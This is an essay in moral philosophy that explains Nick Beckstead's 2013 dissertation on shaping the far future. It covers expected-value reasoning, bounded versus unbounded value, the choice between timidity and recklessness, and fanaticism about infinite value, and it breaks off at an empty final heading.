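# Does shaping the far future require fanaticism? Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation and the work that followed

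## The dissertation's case for the far future and its reliance on small probabilities

Nick Beckstead submitted his doctoral dissertation in moral philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, to Rutgers University in May 2013. The philosopher Larry Temkin supervised it. Beckstead argues that, from a global perspective, how civilisation develops in the far future (the coming millions, billions and trillions of years) matters more than almost anything people usually count when they ask how much good they are doing.

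Longtermism is now the usual name for the view that effects on the far future are a main priority. Strong longtermism is the bolder claim that those effects matter most in the most important decisions people face today. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) defends that claim and cites Beckstead as a precedent. His dissertation gives an unusual amount of space to a problem with its own theory, which he does not solve. He finds in the sixth and seventh of its eight chapters that the simplest assumptions behind his thesis lead to fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any finite good.

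### The rough future-shaping argument

Beckstead's main thesis is that "what matters most (in expectation)" is doing what is best for the general trajectory along which our descendants develop. A trajectory is a rough summary of how the world unfolds over time: how rich and how happy people are, what technology they have, how well things are going overall. "In expectation" means that possible results count in proportion to their probability. "Descendants" covers any valuable successors, whether or not they belong to our species. He gives the reasoning in five steps and calls it the rough future-shaping argument:

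1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would be expected to shape its trajectory in "not-ridiculously-small" ways.
4. If the future has that much expected value and humanity can shape it to that degree, then what matters most is doing what is best for the trajectory.
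5. So that is what matters most.

The bar in step 3 is low. Making the future one millionth better, in expectation, is enough to clear it.

The clearest way to meet it is to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Preventing such a catastrophe is the extreme case of a trajectory change, a very long-lasting change in how civilisation develops. Beckstead's examples of smaller trajectory changes include the framing of the US Constitution, which could easily have come out differently and has been hard to alter since. He thinks a small, lasting improvement in values might be as good a target as extinction risk, because it could be much easier to bring about. Most of his worked examples still concern extinction, because it is simpler to reason about.

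Beckstead limits the claim in other ways. It concerns how good the consequences would be, and he leaves open how much anyone must sacrifice to bring them about. He also does not want everyone to think about the far future all the time. By analogy, a financial trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every trade. He says he does not have great confidence in the thesis, but he believes that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

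### Expected value, utility and Pascal's Wager

A prospect is an option with an uncertain outcome, described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Its expected value is the sum of the values of those outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives a simple example. A game costs a dollar to play and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The player either gains two dollars or loses one, so the expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents. Not playing has an expected value of zero, so anyone who values each dollar equally should play.

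Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, is more flexible. It ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average utility, where an outcome's utility is a number representing how much it counts in the decision. Utility need not be proportional to value. Wilkinson (2022) points out in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that each extra unit of value might add less utility than the one before, and that utility might even have an upper limit.

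Value is bounded if there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, and unbounded otherwise. The difference matters a lot when probabilities are small. Suppose the first good century of civilisation is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. Each further century adds value, but the total never reaches 2, so a one-in-a-million chance of even the longest future is worth less than two millionths. If instead every good century is worth 1, the total has no limit. Then, for any sure good of value *v* and any probability *p* above zero, a chance *p* of a future worth more than *v*/*p* has a higher expected value than the sure good, even if that future is very unlikely.

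Blaise Pascal gave the most famous argument of this kind in the seventeenth century. He reasoned that if God exists, the reward for wagering on God is infinite, while the stake is finite. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the wager is worth making however unlikely God's existence may be. Critics who compare another argument to Pascal's Wager are objecting that it lets the size of the prize outweigh the small chance of winning it.

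### Four assumptions about value

Beckstead values the future by dividing history into long periods (of 100 or 1,000 years, say), scoring how well each one goes, and adding up the scores. He means this as an approximation. The boundaries between periods are arbitrary, and he does not claim that the method works in every conceivable case. The method rests on four assumptions.

Additionality is the assumption that a period in which "standard good things" happen (there are people, their lives are good, society is well organised) goes better than a period in which nothing of value happens. People who hold a strict person-affecting view deny this, because they think that the prospect of someone having a good life does not in itself make it good to create that person. Beckstead argues in Chapter 4 that such views have very implausible consequences, above all about extinction, and that the milder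 versions do not undermine the case for the far future.

The argument depends more on Period Independence, which says that, by and large, what one period adds to the value of history does not depend on how other periods go. Once we know what happens in a period, we need not look elsewhere to say how much it contributes, even though periods causally influence each other. Beckstead's main support is a case called Our Surprising History. World leaders decide, mostly for the sake of future generations, to build a system for deflecting asteroids. Scientists then discover that people from an inaccessible region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that a great many of those people once lived wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that since the universe has already contained so much value, the system matters much less than they had thought. That seems unreasonable, but it is hard to say what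 is wrong with it if good periods count for less once there have been many of them. In chapter 5, Beckstead compares Period Independence with rival views on which later flourishing has diminishing value, and concludes that the rivals fare worse over the whole range of cases.

Temporal Impartiality is the principle that the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs. Beckstead borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. Anyone who discounts harm at 5% a year must say that the earlier injury is more than a hundred times worse, although the two injuries are alike.

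The fourth assumption, Risk Neutrality, is that the value of an uncertain prospect equals its expected value. Beckstead needs it because, as he writes, any given project will in all probability do very little to affect the long-term prospects of civilisation. He must therefore argue that the future is so valuable that even a small chance of improving it is worth a great deal.

If all four hold, the value of a future of equally good periods is proportional to its length, and a chance of that future is worth that value multiplied by the probability. None of the four limits the number of good periods, so value is unbounded on this view.

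### The ten billion years and the one in a million

The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. Beckstead argues that nobody is in a position to put the probability of our descendants lasting that long below 1% or above 99%, and he takes 1%. If they do last that long, they may well have settled planets around other stars, some of which will burn for as much as 100 trillion years. He gives survival to that point another 1%, conditional on the first billion years. The result is

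1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion expected years.

Both 1% figures are deliberately low assumptions, not estimates, and Beckstead thinks the chance of surviving the first billion years is higher than 1%. If future centuries go on average at least as well as the present one, 10 billion years is worth at least 100 million times as much as the last hundred years.

He then compares two things humanity might achieve. The first is helping people now so successfully, worldwide, that this century goes twice as well as it otherwise would, which gains one extra century's worth of value. The second is cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million, for example from 10% to 9.9999%. One millionth of 10 billion years is 10,000 years, or 100 centuries, so the tiny reduction in risk is at least 100 times better.

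Beckstead acknowledges that the comparison leaves out ripple effects, the indirect effects that ordinary good deeds have on the future. His own rough estimate shows that they could be large. If speeding up development by one year shortened a dangerous period and so lowered the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million, it would add 100 expected years. He allows that someone else might estimate a negative effect instead. So the hundredfold advantage holds when the two goals are compared without ripple effects, but it does not show that a charity working on extinction does more good than one curing blindness.

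On Beckstead's cautious estimates, his conclusion depends on space settlement. He does not run the figures for Earth alone, but his assumptions are enough to do it. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years gives 10 million expected years, and reducing the risk by one in a million adds 10 years. This is a tenth of a century, so doubling the value of the present century would be worth more. Reducing the risk is better only if the chance of lasting the full billion years is above 10%. Someone who thinks survival on Earth fairly likely can therefore reach Beckstead's conclusion without space settlement. For someone who keeps to his 1%, the whole advantage of reducing the risk comes from a space settlement scenario with a probability of one in 10,000.

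The one-in-a-million reduction is also a judgement, but Beckstead gives reasons for it. He cites estimates that put the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in a given century at about one in a million. Such an impact could cause human extinction, and astronomers have already tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth. He says smaller nuclear arsenals and better disease surveillance have probably helped too, but does not estimate by how much. In Muehlhauser's interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (July 2013), Beckstead said he had not defended his claim about the size of humanity's possible influence on the distant future as thoroughly as he could have, partly because he feared philosophers would complain that it "isn't philosophy".

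### Where the objection enters

The one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk is a figure for humanity acting together, but no one decides on behalf of all humanity. A simple division, which is not in the dissertation, shows what the figure implies for a single decision. Suppose a million equal projects share the work, so that each lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹². Over 10 billion years, each project is then worth 0.01 expected years of civilisation, a little under four days. With seven billion people alive, roughly the population when Beckstead was writing, four days of civilisation contain more than a million lifetimes' worth of living. Risk Neutrality therefore implies that a donor should prefer one of these projects to saving a hundred thousand lives for certain, even though the project has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction.

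Many people will feel that something has gone wrong by this point, and Beckstead takes that feeling seriously. In the abstract for an online lecture in August 2013, he said he was ready to discuss the objection that his argument is akin to Pascal's Wager, because the chance of changing the very long-term future is small and hard to estimate. The abstract appears in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*.

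These difficulties are separate, because better evidence might help with a probability that is hard to estimate but not with one that is known and tiny. Risk Neutrality sets no threshold below which a chance stops counting. If the project were a million times less likely to succeed and the future a million times longer, the project's expected value would not change. Beckstead himself asks why, if speculative calculations of expected value can justify working on the far future, we shouldn't spend the money on still longer shots, such as attempts to bring about something infinitely good. He calls this a theoretical challenge. He suspects that if his version of the argument fails only because of this difficulty, some other version should work once philosophers have dealt with it, though he grants that this is not obvious.

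Philosophers now use "fanaticism" for two different claims in this area. Beckstead uses it for the claim that any non-zero probability of an infinitely good outcome is better than any probability of a finitely good one. Wilkinson uses it for the claim that, for any guaranteed finite value and any tiny probability, there is some finite payoff so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the guarantee. A person who thinks infinite value is impossible can still be a fanatic in Wilkinson's sense. The closest idea in the dissertation is what Beckstead calls recklessness, a willingness to give up any finite good, however likely, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite one.

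His four assumptions lead almost immediately to fanaticism about finite value. The value of good periods can add up without limit, so there is always a possible future worth more than *v*/*p*, and Risk Neutrality implies that a probability *p* of that future is better than a certainty of *v*. Fanaticism about infinite value requires a further proof, which Beckstead gives in chapter 6. He also argues there that anyone who refuses to be reckless must either sometimes turn down a vastly better payoff to avoid a tiny increase in risk or accept a circular ranking.

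## The Devil at Your Deathbed: what it costs to put a limit on value

Beckstead introduces the choice between timidity and recklessness with a story. God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. It works with probability .9999, and if it fails she dies at once. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability .9999², or about .9998. She accepts, and the devil makes another offer. Each trade multiplies the years of happy life by ten and the chance of getting them by .9999.

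| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | .9999 |
| 1 | 10 | .9998 |
| 2 | 100 | .9997 |
| 3 | 1,000 | .9996 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about .37 |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about .000045 |

Every trade looks good, since she gives up one ten-thousandth of her chance for ten times as much life. But if she makes enough of them, she swaps a near-certainty of a very long life for a ticket that will almost certainly fail.

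Beckstead stops after 10,000 trades and gives the chance at that point as about .000045, or one in 20,000. This is an arithmetical slip: .9999 to the power of 10,000 is about .37, and .000045 is .999 to the power of 10,000. The slip spoils the story a little, because a 37% chance of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years does not look like a foolish thing to want. But the devil only has to keep going. After 100,000 trades the chance really is about .000045, and after a million it is below one in 10⁴³. The argument needs a chance that can get as small as one likes without reaching zero, and more trades supply it. (The later journal version, by Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, has 50,000 trades at .999.)

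### Why one of three things has to go

Two principles pull in opposite directions here. According to the Non-timidity Principle, a prospect is better than a similar one if it has only a very slightly larger probability of a bad outcome and otherwise yields an outcome that is better to a sufficiently great extent. According to the Non-recklessness Principle, if an outcome is good enough and likely enough, there is some very small probability at which no other outcome, however much better, would be preferable to it. (Beckstead's footnote puts this in symbols with the quantifiers in a different order. That version is so weak that a reckless person could accept it, so the argument needs the version in words.)

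Take the ticket for 1,000 years at .9996 as the good and likely outcome.

1. By Non-timidity, 10,000 years at .9995 is better than 1,000 years at .9996, the ticket after that is better still, and so on without end.
2. If "better than" is transitive, every later ticket is therefore better than the 1,000-year ticket, including those that almost never work.
3. By Non-recklessness, some chance is so small that a ticket with that chance is not better than the 1,000-year ticket, whatever it pays.

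Steps 2 and 3 cannot both be true. Someone who gives up Non-timidity must refuse at least one of the devil's trades, and someone who gives up Non-recklessness can go on trading for ever. The only other option is to give up transitivity, so that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead finds this option unsatisfying, but he thinks it is reasonable to become more confident in it because of the problems with the other two. He does not assess it in detail, and refers readers to Larry Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* (2012).

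The devil's particular numbers do not matter, as long as the payoffs grow very fast while the probabilities fall slowly towards zero. For example, the payoffs could grow as cubes (1, 8, 27, 64) while the probability falls by one hundred-millionth each time.

The trades would stop being attractive if extra years of life eventually became worthless, perhaps through boredom. Beckstead doubts that they do, but his main reply to this objection is that the problem arises for any good of which more is better and a lot more is a lot better. The flourishing of civilisation looks like such a good. He suggests that this may explain why some people find it strange to work on preventing extinction, since it can feel like choosing one of the devil's last tickets.

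### How a limit makes a person timid

Under expected utility theory, a person is timid if utility has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't. The reasoning for recklessness is the same as with unbounded value. If there is a limit, a long shot can never be worth more than its probability multiplied by that limit.

The following example, which is not in the dissertation, shows where a timid person stops trading. Suppose the dying woman's utility for *n* happy years is *n*/(*n* + 10¹⁰). One year is worth about one ten-billionth, 10 billion years are worth 1/2, and no number of years is worth as much as 1. She holds a ticket for 10¹³ years, and the devil offers her one for 10¹⁴. The new ticket is 0.01% less likely to work but would give her about 0.09% more utility if it did, so she accepts. He then offers 10¹⁵ years. That ticket is another 0.01% less likely to work and would give her only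 about 0.009% more utility, so she refuses.

No number of extra years would persuade her to accept a 0.01% lower chance. At 10¹⁴ years she is so close to the limit that her utility can rise by at most 0.01%, and the fall in probability would slightly more than cancel that rise. The limit does keep her from being reckless. Ten billion years for certain have a utility of 1/2 for her, so she would never give them up for a prize with a probability below 1/2, however large.

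If we keep to expected utility theory, only a limit on value avoids recklessness. Someone who rejects Period Independence in favour of diminishing value can still be reckless. Suppose the value of a future is the square root of the number of good periods in it. Each period adds less than the one before, but the total has no limit, and quadrupling the number of periods always makes up for halving the chance of getting them. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, is also reckless if there is no limit to how well one person's life can go.

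### Coin flips, suffering and the distant past

Beckstead argues that a limit on value has much stranger consequences than having to refuse one of the devil's trades. Suppose that 10 trillion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the limit, and that she must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The modest bet gives her 10 trillion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The ambitious bet gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. The extra years add almost nothing to her utility, and the second hour of misery lowers it by more. So she must take the modest bet, giving up an even chance of living 10⁶⁷ times as long to avoid an even chance of one more hour of misery.

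How long a life has to be before this happens depends on the utility function. If an hour of misery is as bad for the woman in the example above as her first hour of happy life is good, she would still take the ambitious bet, and the modest bet would have to offer her about 10²⁴ years before she preferred it. But every limited utility function has some such threshold, so I think Beckstead is right that the exact figure is irrelevant. Beckstead and Thomas find the result particularly strange because the probabilities are those of a fair coin, not the tiny ones that made a limit attractive.

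A lower limit on how bad things can get is harder still to accept. Suppose 10 trillion people suffering for a year is close to that limit. In one bet, 10 trillion people suffer for a year on heads, and one person has an enjoyable day on tails. In a second bet, 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year on heads, and the one person has two enjoyable days on tails. Someone who accepts this limit must prefer the second bet, because so close to the limit, the extra suffering subtracts less value than the extra enjoyable day adds. Limiting only how good things can get avoids this result, but it implies that a person should accept any amount of suffering for certain to avoid a tiny risk of some much larger amount.

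A limit also conflicts with Period Independence, and so with the judgement about Our Surprising History that supports it. If value has a limit and the past contained enough of it, the leaders were right to lose interest in deflecting asteroids. In Beckstead's second case, Surprising Cosmology, scientists prove that the universe is infinite and contains many happy and just civilisations about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ light years away. If value has a limit, this discovery would also make the asteroid system nearly pointless.

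Altruists would then, he argues, have good reason to pay for research into the size of the universe, since its size could affect how much their other work matters. Many people also think we may give our own interests some extra weight against the general good. If a larger universe reduces the value of helping others but leaves our own lives as important to us as before, astronomers' findings could make it permissible to ignore the poor. Beckstead does not think the value his own life has for him depends on the size of the universe.

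The philosopher Petra Kosonen identifies a related problem for people who combine total utilitarianism with bounded utilities. They must sometimes favour a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose a coin flip decides whether billions of strangers have wonderful lives (heads) or do not exist (tails), whatever we do. We can give one person either a large benefit on heads or a small benefit on tails. The chance of the large benefit is better for her, and our choice affects nobody else. But on heads the world is already close to the limit on utility, so even the large benefit adds almost nothing, and people who hold this view must favour the small benefit on tails.

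Some intuitions favour a limit. Suppose a civilisation could last another billion years by settling one more planet. Most people would probably say that the settlement matters more if the civilisation has already lasted a billion years than if it has lasted 100 trillion. Beckstead suspects that this comes from a habit of looking at proportions when we should look at absolute amounts. He cites an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), in which participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000.

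He says his suspicion needs more evidence, but a limit also implies much more than the intuition does. If value reaches its limit within the first 100 trillion years, another 10⁸⁰ years of flourishing would be worth essentially nothing. Settling the last planet could even be a mistake, since it might go badly and could hardly do any good. A defender might reply that the limit applies to the total of good and bad together, so a bad ending would not count for much either. But then it would hardly matter if the last billion years were full of suffering.

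### Can the case for the far future survive a limit?

Despite these costs, Beckstead asks in chapter 7 what would follow for his thesis if value did have a limit. The smallest change to his view is what he calls Weakened Period Independence. Under this principle, periods still contribute to the value of history independently of each other, at least while the total is not yet enormous, but in very extreme cases further good or bad periods make a negligible difference. He compares giving up Period Independence altogether to refusing to measure the temperature of soup with a thermometer because it would give wrong readings on the surface of the sun. He admits that it is difficult to say which cases are extreme.

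Whether the total is already enormous depends on how much life there is elsewhere. In Beckstead's terms, a Big Universe is infinite and contains infinitely many instances of intelligent life, a Medium Universe contains a large but finite number, and a Small Universe contains only a few.

In a Big Universe, the sum of value across periods is probably infinitely good, infinitely bad or undefined. If it is infinitely good or bad, the world's value is already at or near its upper or lower limit, and nothing we do matters much. If it is undefined, nobody yet knows how to evaluate our choices, and Beckstead leaves the question open. In a Small Universe, our actions may matter a great deal.

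Beckstead concludes that unless the evidence for a Big Universe is overwhelming, we should ignore that hypothesis for practical purposes and act on the possibility that our choices count. This is sensible for a timid person, but awkward, because most astrophysicists, according to Beckstead, think we do live in a Big Universe. The timid person would be setting her priorities by a possibility she thinks unlikely because her choices matter more if it is true, and a limit on value was supposed to protect her from that kind of reasoning.

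Infinite universes also cause trouble for people who aren't timid. In *Longtermism in an infinite world*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) point out that risk-neutral total utilitarianism, a standard basis for longtermism, seems to imply that none of our options in such a universe is better than any other.

Beckstead's thesis might hold up better in a Medium Universe than he suggests. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that if the population unaffected by our choices is large enough, many theories that do not simply add up value agree in practice with some theory that does. A limited utility function can behave in the same way. Take *n*/(*n* + 10¹⁰) again, with *n* now counting good centuries, and suppose 10²⁰ of them already exist elsewhere. One more century is then worth almost nothing, but a trillion more are still worth nearly a trillion times as much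 as one. The values shrink in about the same proportion, so the order of priorities doesn't change. This depends on the shape of the function, though. If value stops rising at a cap and the universe has already reached it, further centuries add nothing.

A more direct solution is to restrict what Beckstead calls the scope of concern, the set of things that count when we assign value or decide what to do. If only events under our control count, we can ignore remote civilisations and the distant past and reason as if we lived in a Small Universe. The leaders in Our Surprising History can then go back to building their asteroid system.

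Restricting the scope of what we value has its own problems. Suppose we count only what happens in our light cone, the region that a signal from us could ever reach. In one world, things go well inside that region and there is an enormous amount of suffering outside it. In a second world, the suffering is inside and the good things are outside. There is much more outside, so the second world is surely better, yet we would have to call it worse. Beckstead thinks it more plausible to count everything when we judge how good a world is, and to restrict the scope only when we choose what to do. But then someone who wants to do as much good as possible would no longer simply choose the action with the best results, which is also strange.

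It isn't even clear what is under our control. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many people almost exactly like us, who will probably choose as we do. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what we should expect to happen given that we do it, so on this theory their choices may count among the effects of ours. Restricting the scope also doesn't help with the coin flips or the devil's trades, which don't involve remote events.

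If we can nonetheless set the rest of the universe aside, how much the far future matters depends on how high the limit is. Beckstead's simplest proposal is to make the limit absurdly high by giving some clever mathematicians a month to come up with the biggest number they can and setting the limit there. His original argument then works almost unchanged. He is unhappy with this proposal because it is crude and because a person with such a high limit will still take a great many of the long shots that a reckless person takes.

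A low limit reduces the value of preventing extinction, and it may reduce the value of other ways of shaping the future even more. If things go very well, the future's value will be close to the limit anyway, so slightly better values or slightly faster progress would add next to nothing. A limit could therefore push longtermists back towards reducing existential risk and away from the smaller trajectory changes that Beckstead wanted them to consider. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines an upper bound on value as one of three possible arguments for a similar idea, that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or some specific very large amount.

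A rough calculation, not in the dissertation, shows how low the limit can go before the argument fails. Suppose every good century is worth 1 until the total reaches a cap of *C*, and nothing after that. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth about a millionth of *C*, multiplied by the chance that civilisation would last long enough to reach the cap, whereas doubling the value of this century is worth 1.

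If the chance of reaching the cap is 1 in 10,000, the probability Beckstead gives to the full 100 trillion years, the two are equally good when *C* is about 10¹⁰, or a trillion years' worth of value. If the chance is one half, they are equally good when *C* is about 2 million, or 200 million years' worth. (This is slightly unfair to the future. Doubling the value of this century adds nothing if civilisation reaches the cap anyway, and allowing for that brings the 2 million down to about 1 million.)

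Whether a limit on value refutes Beckstead's thesis depends on how low the limit is and how likely civilisation is to survive. Someone who caps value at a million years' worth should prefer to double the value of this century, unless she is almost certain that civilisation will last that long. Someone who thinks survival is fairly likely can accept a much lower limit than Beckstead's mathematicians would choose and still agree with him about extinction.

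It is harder for someone who keeps to Beckstead's cautious figure of 1 in 10,000. They need a limit of at least 10¹⁰, and with a limit that high, a one-in-ten-billion chance of a full future is worth as much as doubling the value of this century for certain. Many people would want a limit in order to rule out bets like that. Beckstead imagines a critic who says that once we have accepted timidity in a few extreme cases, we may as well lower the limit and avoid more crazy long shots. Beckstead thinks this complaint is reasonable, and he has no general method for deciding where to set the limit.

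## God's Shop: how unlimited value leads to fanaticism, and what Beckstead advises

Anyone who finds the implications of a limit on value unacceptable can reject the limit and be reckless instead. Beckstead thinks this option at first seems easier to accept. People are bad at imagining very large goods, so their dislike of reckless bets may be unreliable, and real probabilities may never lead a reckless person to pursue absurdly large finite payoffs. The serious problem comes from infinitely good outcomes.

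He separates the two problems with another story. A customer in God's shop has $20, enough for one item. The first would extend her life by a million years and works 99% of the time. The second works half the time, and its label is too faded for her to tell how many more zeros follow the "1,000,000" in the number of years. The third would let her live forever, but it works only one time in a billion or more, and she can't see how many more zeros that number has.

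If a million years would take a customer close to the limit of how good her life could be, she buys the near-certain million without asking about the missing zeros. A reckless customer asks the shopkeeper to look them up. If she values every year equally, one extra zero is enough to change her choice, because an even chance of 10 million years is worth 5 million years, while the near-certain million is worth 990,000. A fanatic buys the chance of living for ever, however many zeros are missing.

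The two also respond differently to evidence. A reckless person can always be talked out of a particular long shot with evidence that it is even less likely to pay off than she thought, but a fanatic will give up her infinite long shot only if someone proves that it has no chance at all.

### From recklessness to fanaticism

Beckstead proves that a reckless person must also be a fanatic if she accepts transitivity, a preference for infinite over finite good, and what he calls the Sure-Thing Principle. Under that principle, one prospect is better than another if it could turn out better and couldn't turn out worse. For example, winning $5 on any even roll of a die is better than winning $5 only on a six.

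Take any number of happy years she could have for certain, say a million, and any probability above zero, say one in a trillion.

1. Because she is reckless, there is some finite number of years, *k*, such that a one-in-a-trillion chance of *k* years is better than a million years for certain. (If she values every year equally, any *k* above 10¹⁸ will do.)
2. Living for ever is better than living for *k* years, so by the Sure-Thing Principle a one-in-a-trillion chance of living for ever is better than the same chance of *k* years.
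3. By transitivity, a one-in-a-trillion chance of living for ever is better than a million years for certain.

The same steps work for any finite number of years and any probability above zero, so they lead to fanaticism about infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. They give essentially the same proof and stress that it doesn't assume expected utility theory. It applies to anyone who is reckless, for whatever reason.

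The proof affects people's choices only if we add the premise that infinitely good outcomes have a probability above zero. A fanatic who was completely certain that such outcomes were impossible would behave like everyone else.

Beckstead's own argument for the far future meets all these conditions except perhaps the last. Period Independence sets no limit on value, so he is already reckless. If every good period adds to the total, a civilisation that flourishes for ever is better than one that flourishes for any finite time. He also accepts transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle. So unless he gives infinite value a probability of zero, he has to rank humanity's options by their effect on the chance of an infinitely good future, and the number of lives a health programme saves hardly counts.

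### Can fanaticism be made harmless?

Beckstead considers three arguments that fanaticism would make little practical difference. One is that we should give infinite value a probability of zero. He calls this dogmatic, because physicists, futurists and religious believers have described many ways infinite value could come about, and it seems irrational to be certain that all of them are wrong. Someone who was certain would bet her life savings against a penny that they are, and he doubts that many people would make that bet. Tarsney and Wilkinson also find improbable but physically possible scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects on the far future.

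We could instead admit that infinite outcomes are possible but leave them out of our calculations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls this wearing "infinity shades" and shows how it can distort an ordinary decision. In his example, a research council must choose between a group studying a theory on which the universe is infinite and a group studying a theory on which it is finite. The first group's application is slightly stronger, but funding research on a true theory does more good than funding research on a false one. A council that ignores infinite worlds ignores the cases in which the first group is most likely to be right, so it funds the second group despite its weaker application.

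Another argument is that all infinite expectations are equal. If praying has infinite expected value, so does tossing a coin to decide whether to pray, because half of infinity is still infinity. Almost anything we do has some chance of leading to infinite value, so almost all our options tie, and finite considerations can decide between them. Beckstead replies that going to heaven for certain is obviously better than having a one-in-a-million chance of it, and the Sure-Thing Principle supports this judgment.

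His reply doesn't quite cover the choices we face, in which the option with the lower chance of infinite value usually offers something finite as well. Beckstead and Thomas fill this gap by also assuming that A is better than B if A is at least as good supposing that some proposition is true, and better supposing that it is false. It follows that a two-in-a-million chance of heaven is better than a one-in-a-million chance, even if the lower chance comes with a million happy years if you don't get heaven.

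Bostrom considers a related hope, that the infinite possibilities cancel out. They would do so only if, for every strange scenario in which an act brings about infinite good, there were another, exactly as likely, in which it does infinite harm. There may be such pairs, but our estimates of the probabilities depend on analogies, hunches and the opinions of various authorities. Even the smallest difference between them would determine which act was better, so a fanatic might have to make an enormous sacrifice because of a hunch.

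The third argument is better. It relies on what Bostrom calls an "empirical stabilizing assumption", a factual assumption under which aiming for infinite value leads to much the same choices as aiming for finite value. Beckstead assumes that helping our descendants survive and flourish is the best way to pursue either aim. If infinite value is possible, they will be in a far better position than we are to learn how to create it.

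He compares us to someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants people in the future to have telephones. Drafting designs would be pointless. That person would do better to become a teacher or oppose political and religious threats to science, because later generations will want fast long-distance communication if it's possible and will be much better at inventing it.

This is plausible for the present, but it changes some of Beckstead's priorities. We can make the difference between finite and infinite value only if infinite value can be created and nobody else ever has created it or ever will without us. Preventing extinction could make that difference. Beckstead thinks that speeding up development almost certainly wouldn't, and that a small trajectory change couldn't. So a fanatic who only wants to make infinite value more likely should concentrate on existential risk.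 Smaller improvements would matter again if some infinitely good futures were better than others, but only if the value of what happens here didn't depend on what happens in remote parts of the universe.

Beckstead and Thomas object that even if fanatics make the same choices as other people, they make them for the wrong reasons. For a fanatic, the main reason not to smoke would be that she might live long enough for somebody to discover how to give her infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration. Bostrom partly defends this kind of reasoning. He argues that most people have never heard of any systematic moral theory, and that the familiar reasons against genocide would still explain why it is wrong, even if the ultimate reason were an obscure one about infinity.

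In Infinite Research vs. Utopia, the stabilizing assumption fails completely. Our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain, with probability 1 − 10⁻ᴺ for a huge number *N*, that infinite value is impossible. They can use their vast resources to build an extremely good but finite utopia or to look for a way to create infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research. Each failure will make them more certain that it is hopeless, but never completely certain, so they will never stop.

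The assumption works for us because we can leave the problem to people better equipped to solve it. These descendants can't, because nobody after them will have better technology.

### Why a limit on value may not be enough

Someone who thinks value is limited avoids fanaticism, though she faces the problems Beckstead raises for timidity. But she would have to be very confident to give no credence to moral theories on which value is unlimited. Beckstead argues that if she gives them any credence, she may have to be reckless anyway.

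He shows this by giving a new interpretation to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi's theorem is about how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members. Beckstead replaces the members with the moral theories in which a person has some credence, and the society with her overall ranking of what to do. He makes three assumptions:

- Each of the theories ranks prospects by expected utility.
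- So does her overall ranking.
- If every theory ranks A at least as high as B, so does she, and if at least one of them also ranks A higher, she ranks A higher. This is the Pareto assumption.

Her overall utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, *U* = *a*₁*U*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ, with every weight above zero. Suppose *U*₁ can never exceed 1, while *U*₂ counts happy years without limit, and she gives *U*₂ a weight of only one in a billion. Then 10¹⁸ happy years still add a billion to the total, and more years add more. A small weight makes the unlimited theory less important in ordinary cases, but it doesn't give the sum a limit. So she is reckless and, by the earlier proof, also a fanatic.

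Philosophers often doubt that a common scale exists for comparing, say, a unit of value for total utilitarians with a unit for average utilitarians. The theorem doesn't require such a scale, because it relies only on the weights being positive, whatever their size.

Beckstead admits that the argument has limits. Nobody should be completely certain of expected utility theory, so in practice people will have some credence in theories that don't satisfy the first assumption. The theorem then shows only what to do if expected utility theory is right, which is one consideration among others. Two unlimited theories could also cancel out exactly, as total utilitarianism and its opposite would for someone who believed them equally, but he thinks it would be a "bizarre miracle" if all the unlimited theories cancelled out. Beckstead and Thomas add that the Pareto assumption is most plausible when the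 probabilities of ordinary events don't depend on which moral theory is true.

They also mention ways to avoid the conclusion, such as following only the moral theory in which we have most credence, or denying that there are any interesting rules for acting under moral uncertainty. The conclusion is harder to escape for people who want to maximise expected value across moral theories. Calvin Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, agrees that this approach inherits the problem of fanaticism from expected value theory.

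### Different theories for different cases

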